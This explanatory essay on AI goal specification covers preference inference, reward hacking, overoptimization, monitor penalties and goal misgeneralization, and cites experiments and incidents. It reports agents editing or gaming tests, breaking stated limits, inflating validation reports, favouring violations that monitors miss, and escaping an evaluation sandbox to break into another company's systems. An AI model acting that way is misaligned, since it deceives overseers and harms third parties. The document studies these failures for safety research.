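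More observation cannot help, because the observer in this argument already knows π perfectly in the environment. When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But each absurd pair needs only a few more lines of code than π, so the absurd pairs are among the simplest explanations.

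A sensible explanation has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes sensible explanations considerably longer than absurd ones.

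A more troubling result has a proof that does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair produces a new pair that predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, but has the opposite goal. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", though it is hard to see why an ordinary language would need much extra code for a minus sign.

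The choice between explanations with identical predictions matters for an assistant that acts on somebody's inferred goals, because it would help the person under one explanation and do the opposite under the other. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, accepts that the choice has no practical importance for scientific theories, since people can make predictions equally well with either one.

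People still infer each other's goals, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Developers would have to build similar assumptions into a machine. They therefore rule out inference without assumptions, but leave open how strong the assumptions need to be.

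Fairly weak assumptions about how an agent behaves are sometimes enough. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who wrongly assumes a softmax agent still recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, provided that the real agent takes the best actions more often than any others in every state. This condition allows for random slips, but not for someone who wants healthy teeth and puts off the dentist nine times in ten. The analyst would wrongly infer that this person prefers to stay away. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties with this in 2019, and that Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of human bias can cause large errors, which shrink as the models improve.

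The same doubt arises about trained systems. When a language model leaves a bug in code it was asked to fix, it may lack the skill to remove it, or it may have learned an objective other than producing working code.

### Underspecification in ordinary machine learning

Models that only make predictions, without rewards or plans, have a version of the same problem. Let x₁ be 1 when a traffic light is red and x₂ be 1 when the car in front shows its brake lights. Suppose a model computes how hard to brake as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that in the recorded drives the two signals always come on together and the driver then brakes fully. Any weights that add up to 1 fit these recordings perfectly. At an empty junction with a red light, a model with weights of 1 and 0 brakes fully, one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 brakes at half strength, and one with weights of 0 and 1 does not brake.

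Gradient training cannot correct this, because the two signals are identical in the data, so training always adjusts both weights by the same amount. If they start at the random values 0.3 and −0.1, training adds 0.4 to each and stops at 0.7 and 0.3. A different random start produces a car with different final weights. More recordings of the same kind would not remove these differences, and every version gets a perfect score on held-out recordings.

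In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification and showed that it was common in practice. They trained groups of models by the same procedure on the same data, changing only details such as the random starting values. The models in a group scored about equally on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests built to resemble new conditions. Some of the models were trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, and their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on ordinary held-out images.

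When several rules fit the data, training a large neural network favours some kinds of rule over others. This tendency comes from the training method, and it may or may not favour the rule the designers intended. To find out which rule a car has learned, the designers need at least one recording in which the light is red and no car is waiting in front.

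## When the stated goal is not what the designer wanted

A designer can also state a single, precise goal and find that it was the wrong one. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress along the course, and the researchers used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

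This is called reward hacking, where a system scores well on the specification in a way that defeats the intended objective. The boat agent didn't need to be cunning, as the word "hacking" might suggest. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the total score, and circling raised it more than racing.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had encountered the problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for moving towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, earning points on half of each circle and losing none on the other half. Potential shaping would have prevented this error, but it only keeps an added bonus from distorting an otherwise correct reward. It would not have helped in CoastRunners, where the faulty score was the whole reward.

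### When a proxy can be hacked

Joar Skalse and three colleagues gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, and let P(π) be its average reward under the proxy. The proxy is hackable within a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which:

P(π′) > P(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a driverless car can treat each booking in one of three ways:

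| What the car does | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the passenger | 10 | 10 |
| Circles the ring road | 1 | 9 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank the three policies in the same order, so a designer who compared only those would find no conflict. But a fourth policy, delivering half the passengers and staying parked for the other bookings, averages 5 on both measures. If training moves the car from that policy to constant circling, the proxy rises from 5 to 9 while the true reward falls from 5 to 1.

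Skalse and his colleagues proved that this problem is almost unavoidable when the set contains every policy, including those that choose at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because each average is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. When two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. With a finite list of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be unhackable, as in the table.

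By this definition, a proxy is hackable if a harmful switch exists, but training may never make that switch. For example, a car that found the best policy for the proxy in the table would deliver every passenger. A designer using a hackable proxy therefore has no guarantee against a harmful switch, but can't tell from hackability alone how much damage to expect.

### How quality rises and then falls

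In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the harm from over-optimizing a proxy reward. Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the large model, treating its score as the true reward.

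They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so no parameters change. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's true reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

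- Best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes, and both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among 148 responses gives d = 2 and the maximum true reward of 1. Choosing among 22,000 gives d = 3, and the true reward drops to 0.75. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

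The reinforcement learning curve peaks at the distance d where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. Reinforcement learning had to move the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain, so the risk at a given distance differs between the two methods.

Developers commonly use two methods to limit over-optimization of the reward. Early stopping ends training when fresh human ratings, or some other measure outside the reward, stop improving. The KL penalty used in RLHF limits how far the policy moves from its starting model. Gao and his colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true reward, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Either method can keep a policy near the point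 where true reward peaks, but the developer still needs an outside measure to find that point.

In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO, even though DPO does not use a separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before training had gone through the data once.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in the same year that a drift penalty can fail when a grader's rare errors are extreme. Suppose ordinary responses score around 0, but the grader mistakenly gives 10,000 to a response that the starting model writes once in a million times. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average score by 100, while its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08. A penalty strong enough to cancel that gain would also prevent nearly all useful learning. The reward models they examined did not appear to have such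 extreme errors, so the result limits what the penalty can guarantee but doesn't show that typical graders cause this failure.

When a program does the grading, its errors are specific gaps, such as a missing test, and a smooth curve may not describe what happens once a policy finds one. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models earned reward for passing one visible test while the researchers held back others. A useful measure is the difference between a model's pass rate on the visible test and its pass rate on all the tests. For two of the three detectors used, this difference stayed below 10 percentage points in every run with the strongest drift penalty, so a drift penalty still seems to help with program graders. But the difference is also zero for a model that fails every test, so a small difference alone does not show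 that the model learned to write working code.

### More work and more violations

A score can measure useful work accurately and still be the wrong goal because it leaves out a rule about how to do the work. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, November 2026) studied this problem using tasks that could be solved within the rules, but where a solution that broke a rule earned more reward than any permitted one. The instructions stated the rules, but the reward did not depend on them. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on these tasks with GRPO.

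In one task, the agent completed jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service. Its requests were limited, but the software did not enforce the limit, and the reward measured only completed work. The table compares the model before training with two trained versions. The last column shows the version that also lost a point for any violation.

| Result on the service-request task | Before training | Trained on work only | Trained with a penalty |
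|---|---|---|---|
| Real work with the larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Real work with the smaller allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts that broke a rule (smaller allowance) | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts where a violation earned more than any permitted solution could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |

Training on work alone made the model better at the job, even when it had permission for everything it did, but also made it far more likely to exceed a limit. An engineer who checked only the quality of the finished work would have approved the change.

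In another task, the agent repaired software and published a validation report, which determined its reward. Training pushed the reported score close to its maximum. Under the looser rules, the amount of real repair fell from 0.926 to 0.208. Under the stricter rules, violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. This task resembles the boat race more closely than the service-request task does, because the agent raised the measurement while the work got worse. In the service-request task, the agent did genuine work, and the designer's mistake was to leave the limit out of the reward.

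Training led the model to break rules it had previously followed. On nine service-request cases, the model broke no rules in 36 attempts before training, but did so in 32 of 36 afterward. Reducing the proportion of faulty tasks in the training data mostly delayed the violations. When only a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, 18.8% of attempts contained a profitable violation, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training when every task rewarded them. With continued training on the one-quarter mixture, the share reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

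The model has only four billion parameters. Shen notes that larger models may start out safer and that nobody has yet tested whether training changes them more or less than it changes a model this size.

### Unclear goals and bad goals

Sometimes the fault is in the instructions given to an already trained system. In October 2026, Ozer and Nti gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks that no honest solution could fully satisfy (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 2026). Each task had a written description of a function and five tests, one of which contradicted the description. In one task, the function had to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the description and not to change the test file, but also that a task counted as accepted when all tests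 passed. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or fitted its solution to the contradictory test.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes. Among the other five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them.

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the description took priority over any test that contradicted it. With that sentence, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. These included 200 episodes from the five models, which had cheated in 88% of the matching original episodes. In 279 of the 280, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the problem. A note that a human auditor would review every file change had reduced cheating much less, and only by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, not by DeepSeek or Qwen.

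The comparison was exploratory, since Ozer and Nti had not registered it in advance. Besides setting a priority, the added wording told the agent to leave the test failing and explain why, and it called such a report an acceptable outcome. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the priority and how much from giving the agent an acceptable way to finish.

Still, the two cases show the difference between an unclear goal and a bad one. Ozer and Nti's agents had two instructions they could not both follow, and nothing specified which took priority. Better wording fixed this because every model could already follow the description. Shen's instructions were clear, but the model violated them more often after training because training rewarded violations. Repeating the rule in the instructions would not have changed that reward.

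Lack of clarity does not excuse everything the agents did. According to two judging models, the agents recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating episodes but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30%. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. When an agent chooses the wrong priority but explains why, the user has a chance to correct it. The two Claude models needed no clarification, so training can evidently produce better defaults for conflicts that nobody foresaw.

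Explicit instructions have worked less completely in other tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% with explicit prohibitions. The prohibitions forbade something that the task rewarded, whereas Ozer and Nti's wording resolved a contradiction and made an honest report acceptable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study cheated on cybersecurity tasks in the same month.

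Examples of what a grader has accepted can also outweigh an instruction. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments in which Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School told coding agents not to get around a faulty test. In one experiment, all the agents had the same written rule, but 94% of those that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke it, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

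These rates may not hold for the next generation of models. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 44 model versions, did not predict whether they would rise or fall. Developers train against reward hacking, but more capable models may find shortcuts more easily. In December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covered a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

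### Incidents outside experiments

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit specified software weaknesses and submit the answers they found there. Gans and Holden (2026) note in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorized means. They continued because they expected the grader to check their methods, but it did not. OpenAI valued the safety of another company's systems more than a high score, but the score did not account for that safety. The incident alone does not show which part of training produced the behaviour.

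People who use deployed agents describe many smaller failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 such reports from public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness. The collection describes its entries as reports, not verified events. People also tend to post about failures more than uneventful work, so the counts cannot show how often agents misbehave or how often a faulty reward was the cause.

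### Penalizing the violations that a monitor detects

An obvious response is to have a monitor look for violations during training and subtract points for each one it finds. Suppose a violation earns 1, honest work earns 0.6, and detection costs 1. If the monitor detects a violation with probability p, violating earns 1 − p on average. This is more than 0.6 whenever p is below 0.4. In general, violating pays when:

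p × penalty < reward for violating − reward for honest work

With these numbers, honest work is the better choice if a monitor catches half of all violations. But if the task has no honest solution, honest work earns nothing, and violating the rules is the better choice at any detection rate below 100%.

Hochberg's November 2026 analysis covers the cases in between. Let w be the agent's estimate of the probability that a task has no honest solution. Honest work earns 0.6 × (1 − w) on average. At a detection rate of 0.5, a violation earns 0.5, which is more than honest work earns once w exceeds about 0.17. A penalty can therefore restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident of solving but fail to do so on tasks that look doubtful. Doubtful tasks are common enough to matter. In the benchmark behind the July incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and Hochberg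 reports that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The penalty also changes which violations earn the most reward. Suppose the monitor catches one kind 90% of the time and another kind 50% of the time. Without a penalty, both earn a reward of 1. With it, the first earns 0.1 and the second 0.5, so training favours the second. If the agent switches to the second kind, the monitor's alarms fall by almost half although the number of violations stays the same. A developer who judged the penalty by those alarms would think it had worked. Hochberg's model also deducts reward for violations that are harder to detect, so the switch increases the agent's reward only if the penalty it avoids is larger than that deduction.

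In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that when violations increase reward on average, training can favour policies that treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want. Separate training in good behaviour may not correct this, because an agent that can tell the two settings apart can learn to follow the rules in only one of them. More training can then make the system less safe. Baum accepts that a better monitor helps but thinks it leaves developers in a contest where even one loss might be unacceptable.

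These arguments identify the behaviour that would earn the most reward, but training may not find it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a policy sometimes produces, and in Hochberg's simulations very rare behaviour did not always spread before training ended. The 266 published runs give some evidence in favour of penalties. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 comparable runs (72%) had gaps of more than 30 percentage points between the visible test and the full set. At penalty weights of 1, 3 and 10, the shares were 53%, 34% and 14%. Hochberg says these data do not show that penalties increased concealment. Trusting the detector alone is still dangerous, because 33 of the 67 runs that passed two checks based on its scores had gaps above 10 points.

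Shen's penalty worked better than Baum's argument might suggest, but most developers lack the exact record of every action that let a program detect every violation in Shen's tasks. When detection is certain (p = 1), a penalty need only exceed the extra reward from violating. Shen's penalty eliminated profitable violations on the service-request task while leaving useful work above its starting level. It was less effective on a model that had already learned to break the rules. After further training with the penalty, that model still committed violations in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 after further training without it.

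### Why a larger penalty is not always enough

If detection is rare, a developer can try to compensate with a larger penalty. At a detection rate of 1%, a penalty above 40 would outweigh the 0.4 advantage of violating. The economists Gans and Holden point out that an AI developer has more freedom to do this than an employer or a court, because a person can lose only so much, while a penalty in a training objective has no such limit. They conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives and agents cannot learn in advance when an audit will come.

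A large penalty also magnifies the effect of the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor flags honest work with probability f, honest work earns a higher expected reward only when (p − f) × penalty exceeds 0.4. When the monitor flags violations 5% of the time and honest work 4% of the time, the penalty must again exceed 40. If it flags both equally often, no penalty is large enough to make honest work the better choice.

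The training algorithm may also cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth commits a detected violation, the violation has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, whether the violation loses 1 point or 100. *TAP* (2026) tested the effect on agents that could check for risks before acting, for a small deduction from their reward. Even with negative rewards 4 or 8 times as large, most episodes in the risky setting ended in a violation. The agent kept learning to skip the check from groups in which nothing went wrong.

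Another experiment with GRPO had more success because a larger penalty changed the ranking of the outcomes. *hacktrace* (2026) gave a reward of 1 for passing a visible test and subtracted λ times a monitor's score, which ran from 0 to 1. A shortcut with a monitor score of 0.8 would earn 0.2 at λ = 1, more than the 0 for an honest failure, but −0.6 at λ = 2. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions used shortcuts. The share fell to 30–39% at λ = 1 and to 1–5% at λ = 2 and λ = 10. So a penalty has to be large enough to rank a detected shortcut below an honest failure. Beyond that point, GRPO causes further increases to have little effect.

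### Removing the gain from a violation

Developers can also remove the reward for a violation. If a violation earns nothing whether or not anyone notices it, honest work earns more reward at every detection rate, and hiding a violation brings no benefit. In CoastRunners, this would have meant awarding points for progress along the course. In a coding task, it means repairing the faulty test. Hochberg recommends trying such repairs before penalties. Repairs also avoid some side effects of training against a monitor, such as teaching a model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. They also avoid teaching models to cheat, and models that learned to cheat in one setting have gone on to misbehave in others.

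A repair cannot make an impossible task solvable, so Hochberg also considers rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that it cannot finish. Suppose such a report earns 0.7, but developers check some reports and give no reward if the task was solvable. If the task is certainly impossible, reporting earns more than a violation, which earns 0.5. If the task is certainly solvable, checking half of the reports lowers their average reward to 0.35, so honest work remains better at 0.6. With half of the reports checked, a violation still earns the most when the chance that the task is impossible is between about 17% and 43%. Checking only 34% of reports would eliminate that range, but checking fewer than that would lead the agent to give up on tasks it had a good chance of solving.

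The right share depends on how much reward an undetected violation brings, which developers cannot measure with the monitor they use in training. The timing of the reward for honest reports also mattered in Hochberg's simulations of a single network. Honest reports nearly always spread when they were rewarded from the start of training, but often failed to spread when the reward began at the same time as the penalty.

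OpenAI has adopted part of this approach since July. Its expanded graders score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. According to Hochberg, the company does not change the rewards for attempts that its separate misalignment monitors flag, because penalties could teach agents to hide the behavior. However, developers fix the flaws in the reward that their monitors reveal, so the remaining flaws are those the monitors do not detect.

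## When the stated goal is right and the system learns another

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with monsters and obstacles. They wanted it to collect coins, and the reward matched their intention, with 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. But in every training level the coin lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in new levels, the agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

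Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the specification was correct in training. The agent scores well in training but badly on the same reward once the situation changes, whereas in reward hacking the unwanted behaviour itself scores well, as it did for the boat circling its lagoon.

### Competence and incompetence

Systems can also fail in new situations because their abilities stop working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both failures. The agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it did not know at first, and lost points for visiting the wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

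When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot past every obstacle and kept losing points, doing far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent following the bot could observe that it was losing points, so it had the information it needed to stop and explore. Another team had built the agent to learn from others, and nobody had designed it to fail this way.

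Shah and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the system must still have the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit a different goal. They count an ability as present if a little further training or a better prompt would bring it out, though they call this definition provisional.

### Mazes, keys and a wall with a hole in it

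Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. But shape tended to matter more than colour in the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026).

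A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies like collecting keys when these are simpler than the intended goal or can be achieved more often.

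The CoinRun agent could have learned either to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The researchers had trained the agent with PPO, which uses one network to choose actions and a second to predict reward. The second network predicted the most reward near the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The two networks had learned different proxies for the coin, so anyone who used the second to infer what the agent was pursuing would have wrongly concluded that it was the wall.

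### Two cues that always agree

A small calculation shows how a correct signal can teach the wrong rule. Suppose a learner chooses left or right, and in training the coin and the end wall are always on the same side. The coin is a cue of strength 1. The wall is easier to see and has strength 2. Each cue adds its strength times a learned weight w to the score for going right, or subtracts it if the cue is on the left:

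score = ±1 × w_coin ± 2 × w_wall

probability of going right = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A small change in the wall's weight changes the score twice as much as the same change in the coin's weight, so gradient training adjusts the wall's weight twice as fast. If both weights start at zero, the wall's stays twice the coin's, so training might stop with the wall's weight at 2 and the coin's at 1.

| Level | Score for going right | Probability of going right |
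|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall both on the right | 1 + 4 = 5 | 99.3% |
| Wall on the right, no coin | 4 | 98.2% |
| Wall on the right, coin on the left | 4 − 1 = 3 | 95.3% |

The learner has given the coin some weight, but too little to change its choice. More training on the same levels would make the error worse. With weights of 2 and 4, the probability of running away from the coin rises to 99.8%.

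Real networks also tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave models two cues that sometimes disagreed and could differ in reliability. Linear models, like the learner above, gave the cues nearly the right weights. Networks with nonlinear layers favoured the easier cue, sometimes even when it was less reliable, and deeper networks favoured it more strongly. In one image test, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the right answer, and a standard vision network relied too much on whichever shape was larger.

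### The same failure in language models

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each, a computer asked the user for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but every example included a question to the user. This case involved no reward and no change to the model's parameters.

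*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a closer parallel to the coin game. The researchers turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, always put the correct answer at option A, and trained models on them with GRPO. Every reward was correct, but choosing A without solving the problem earned the same reward as solving it. On new questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 82% without the biased training and 25% expected from guessing.

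The models could still do at least some of the mathematics. In 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, according to a judging model, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the model selected a wrong option. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the share at 19%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not use the shortcut. Size alone does not explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B did use it and is bigger than one of those models.

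### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which the two goals require different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it in tests, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins placed elsewhere.

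The two-cue learner shows why a few such levels can have a large effect. Suppose it has weights of 1 and 2 and is given a level with the coin on the left. If it is trained on the right answer, the correction is proportional to 0.95, the probability it gave to the wrong one. In an ordinary level this probability is only 0.007, so one unusual level has about 140 times the effect of an ordinary one. Unusual levels would start to reduce the wall's weight even if they made up only 2% of training. They have less effect on a learner trained only by reward, because it earns the reward for going left only when it happens to go left, about 5% of the time. At these weights, unusual levels would have to make up about 13% of training before the wall's weight began to fall.

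In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The mouse collected more cheese in tests as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Developers also have to know what to vary in the training data. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic for someone who always met friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than follow its user's preferences, and few developers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic. A system can also create a situation it did not face in training. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it learned to value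 shields. In longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

Varying the training data after a model has learned the wrong rule is less reliable. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but others still favoured answer A. On 50 questions from other school and college subjects, two of the retrained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 84% of the time.

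### Asking which goal the designers meant

A system could instead consider several possible goals and ask which one is intended. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with an agent trained on levels with the coin at the right. The agent explored 50 new levels without reward information. A proprietary algorithm compared what the agent saw there with its training experience and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin function, which was then used to train the agent.

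It then collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. The standard agent collected it in 59.1%, but a simple program that always moved right did so in 55.5% by accident, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably luck. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates, without asking anyone, reached 65.4%.

One human answer therefore helped a good deal, but only because the right goal was among the candidates and the person could recognize it from a picture. The method also needed access to the new kind of level before the final test. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on a single game, and outsiders can't examine the algorithm. Shah and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which a system keeps every rule that fits its training and defers to people whenever the rules disagree. But so many rules may fit that the system would ask constantly.

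Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used feedback from a language model instead of a person. They gave GPT-4 sample runs from the cheese maze, and in 80% of queries its responses identified that the training levels did not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this reward. Its test performance improved for seven of the region sizes they tried. It did not improve when the cheese was always exactly in the corner, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were then the same action, so even a perfect reward model could not favour one over the other.

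### Training on the levels with the most regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning is expected-value training. It looks for the policy π with the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels:

maximise E[ V(π, θ) ]

V(π, θ) is the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ. If a wrong goal reduces reward only in rare levels, it barely lowers the average of V across all training levels. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies away from the wall in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the wall and misses every moved coin averages 0.99, and a perfect agent averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce either agent.

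Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The maximum runs over all policies π′. Minimax regret training uses an adversary, a second procedure that chooses the levels in which the policy has the most regret, while the policy learns to make even that regret small:

minimise over π the largest G(π, θ) over all levels θ

The agent that runs to the wall has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in levels with a moved coin. The adversary would therefore give it only levels with a moved coin until it learned to collect the coin.

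Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general version of this contrast between maximizing average return and minimizing worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. In their setup, returns lie between 0 and 1, and a level distinguishes the goals if a policy can be perfect by the proxy and still lose more than C of the true return. Such levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, and on all other levels, any policy that is perfect by the proxy is also perfect by the true goal. If α is no larger than ε, the error that training tolerates, then some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its true return falls short of the best by more than βC. But any policy whose worst-case regret is within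 ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

The guarantee holds if a policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels.

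Nobody needs to know what the proxy is, which is an advantage over listing situations by hand. But the guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The reward must remain correct in the rare levels, and developers must be able to train in those levels. The adversary must find the level with the most regret, though the bound weakens only in proportion to its error. Deployment must also contain only levels that the adversary could have chosen, so the theorem would not cover a pandemic that no simulator could generate.

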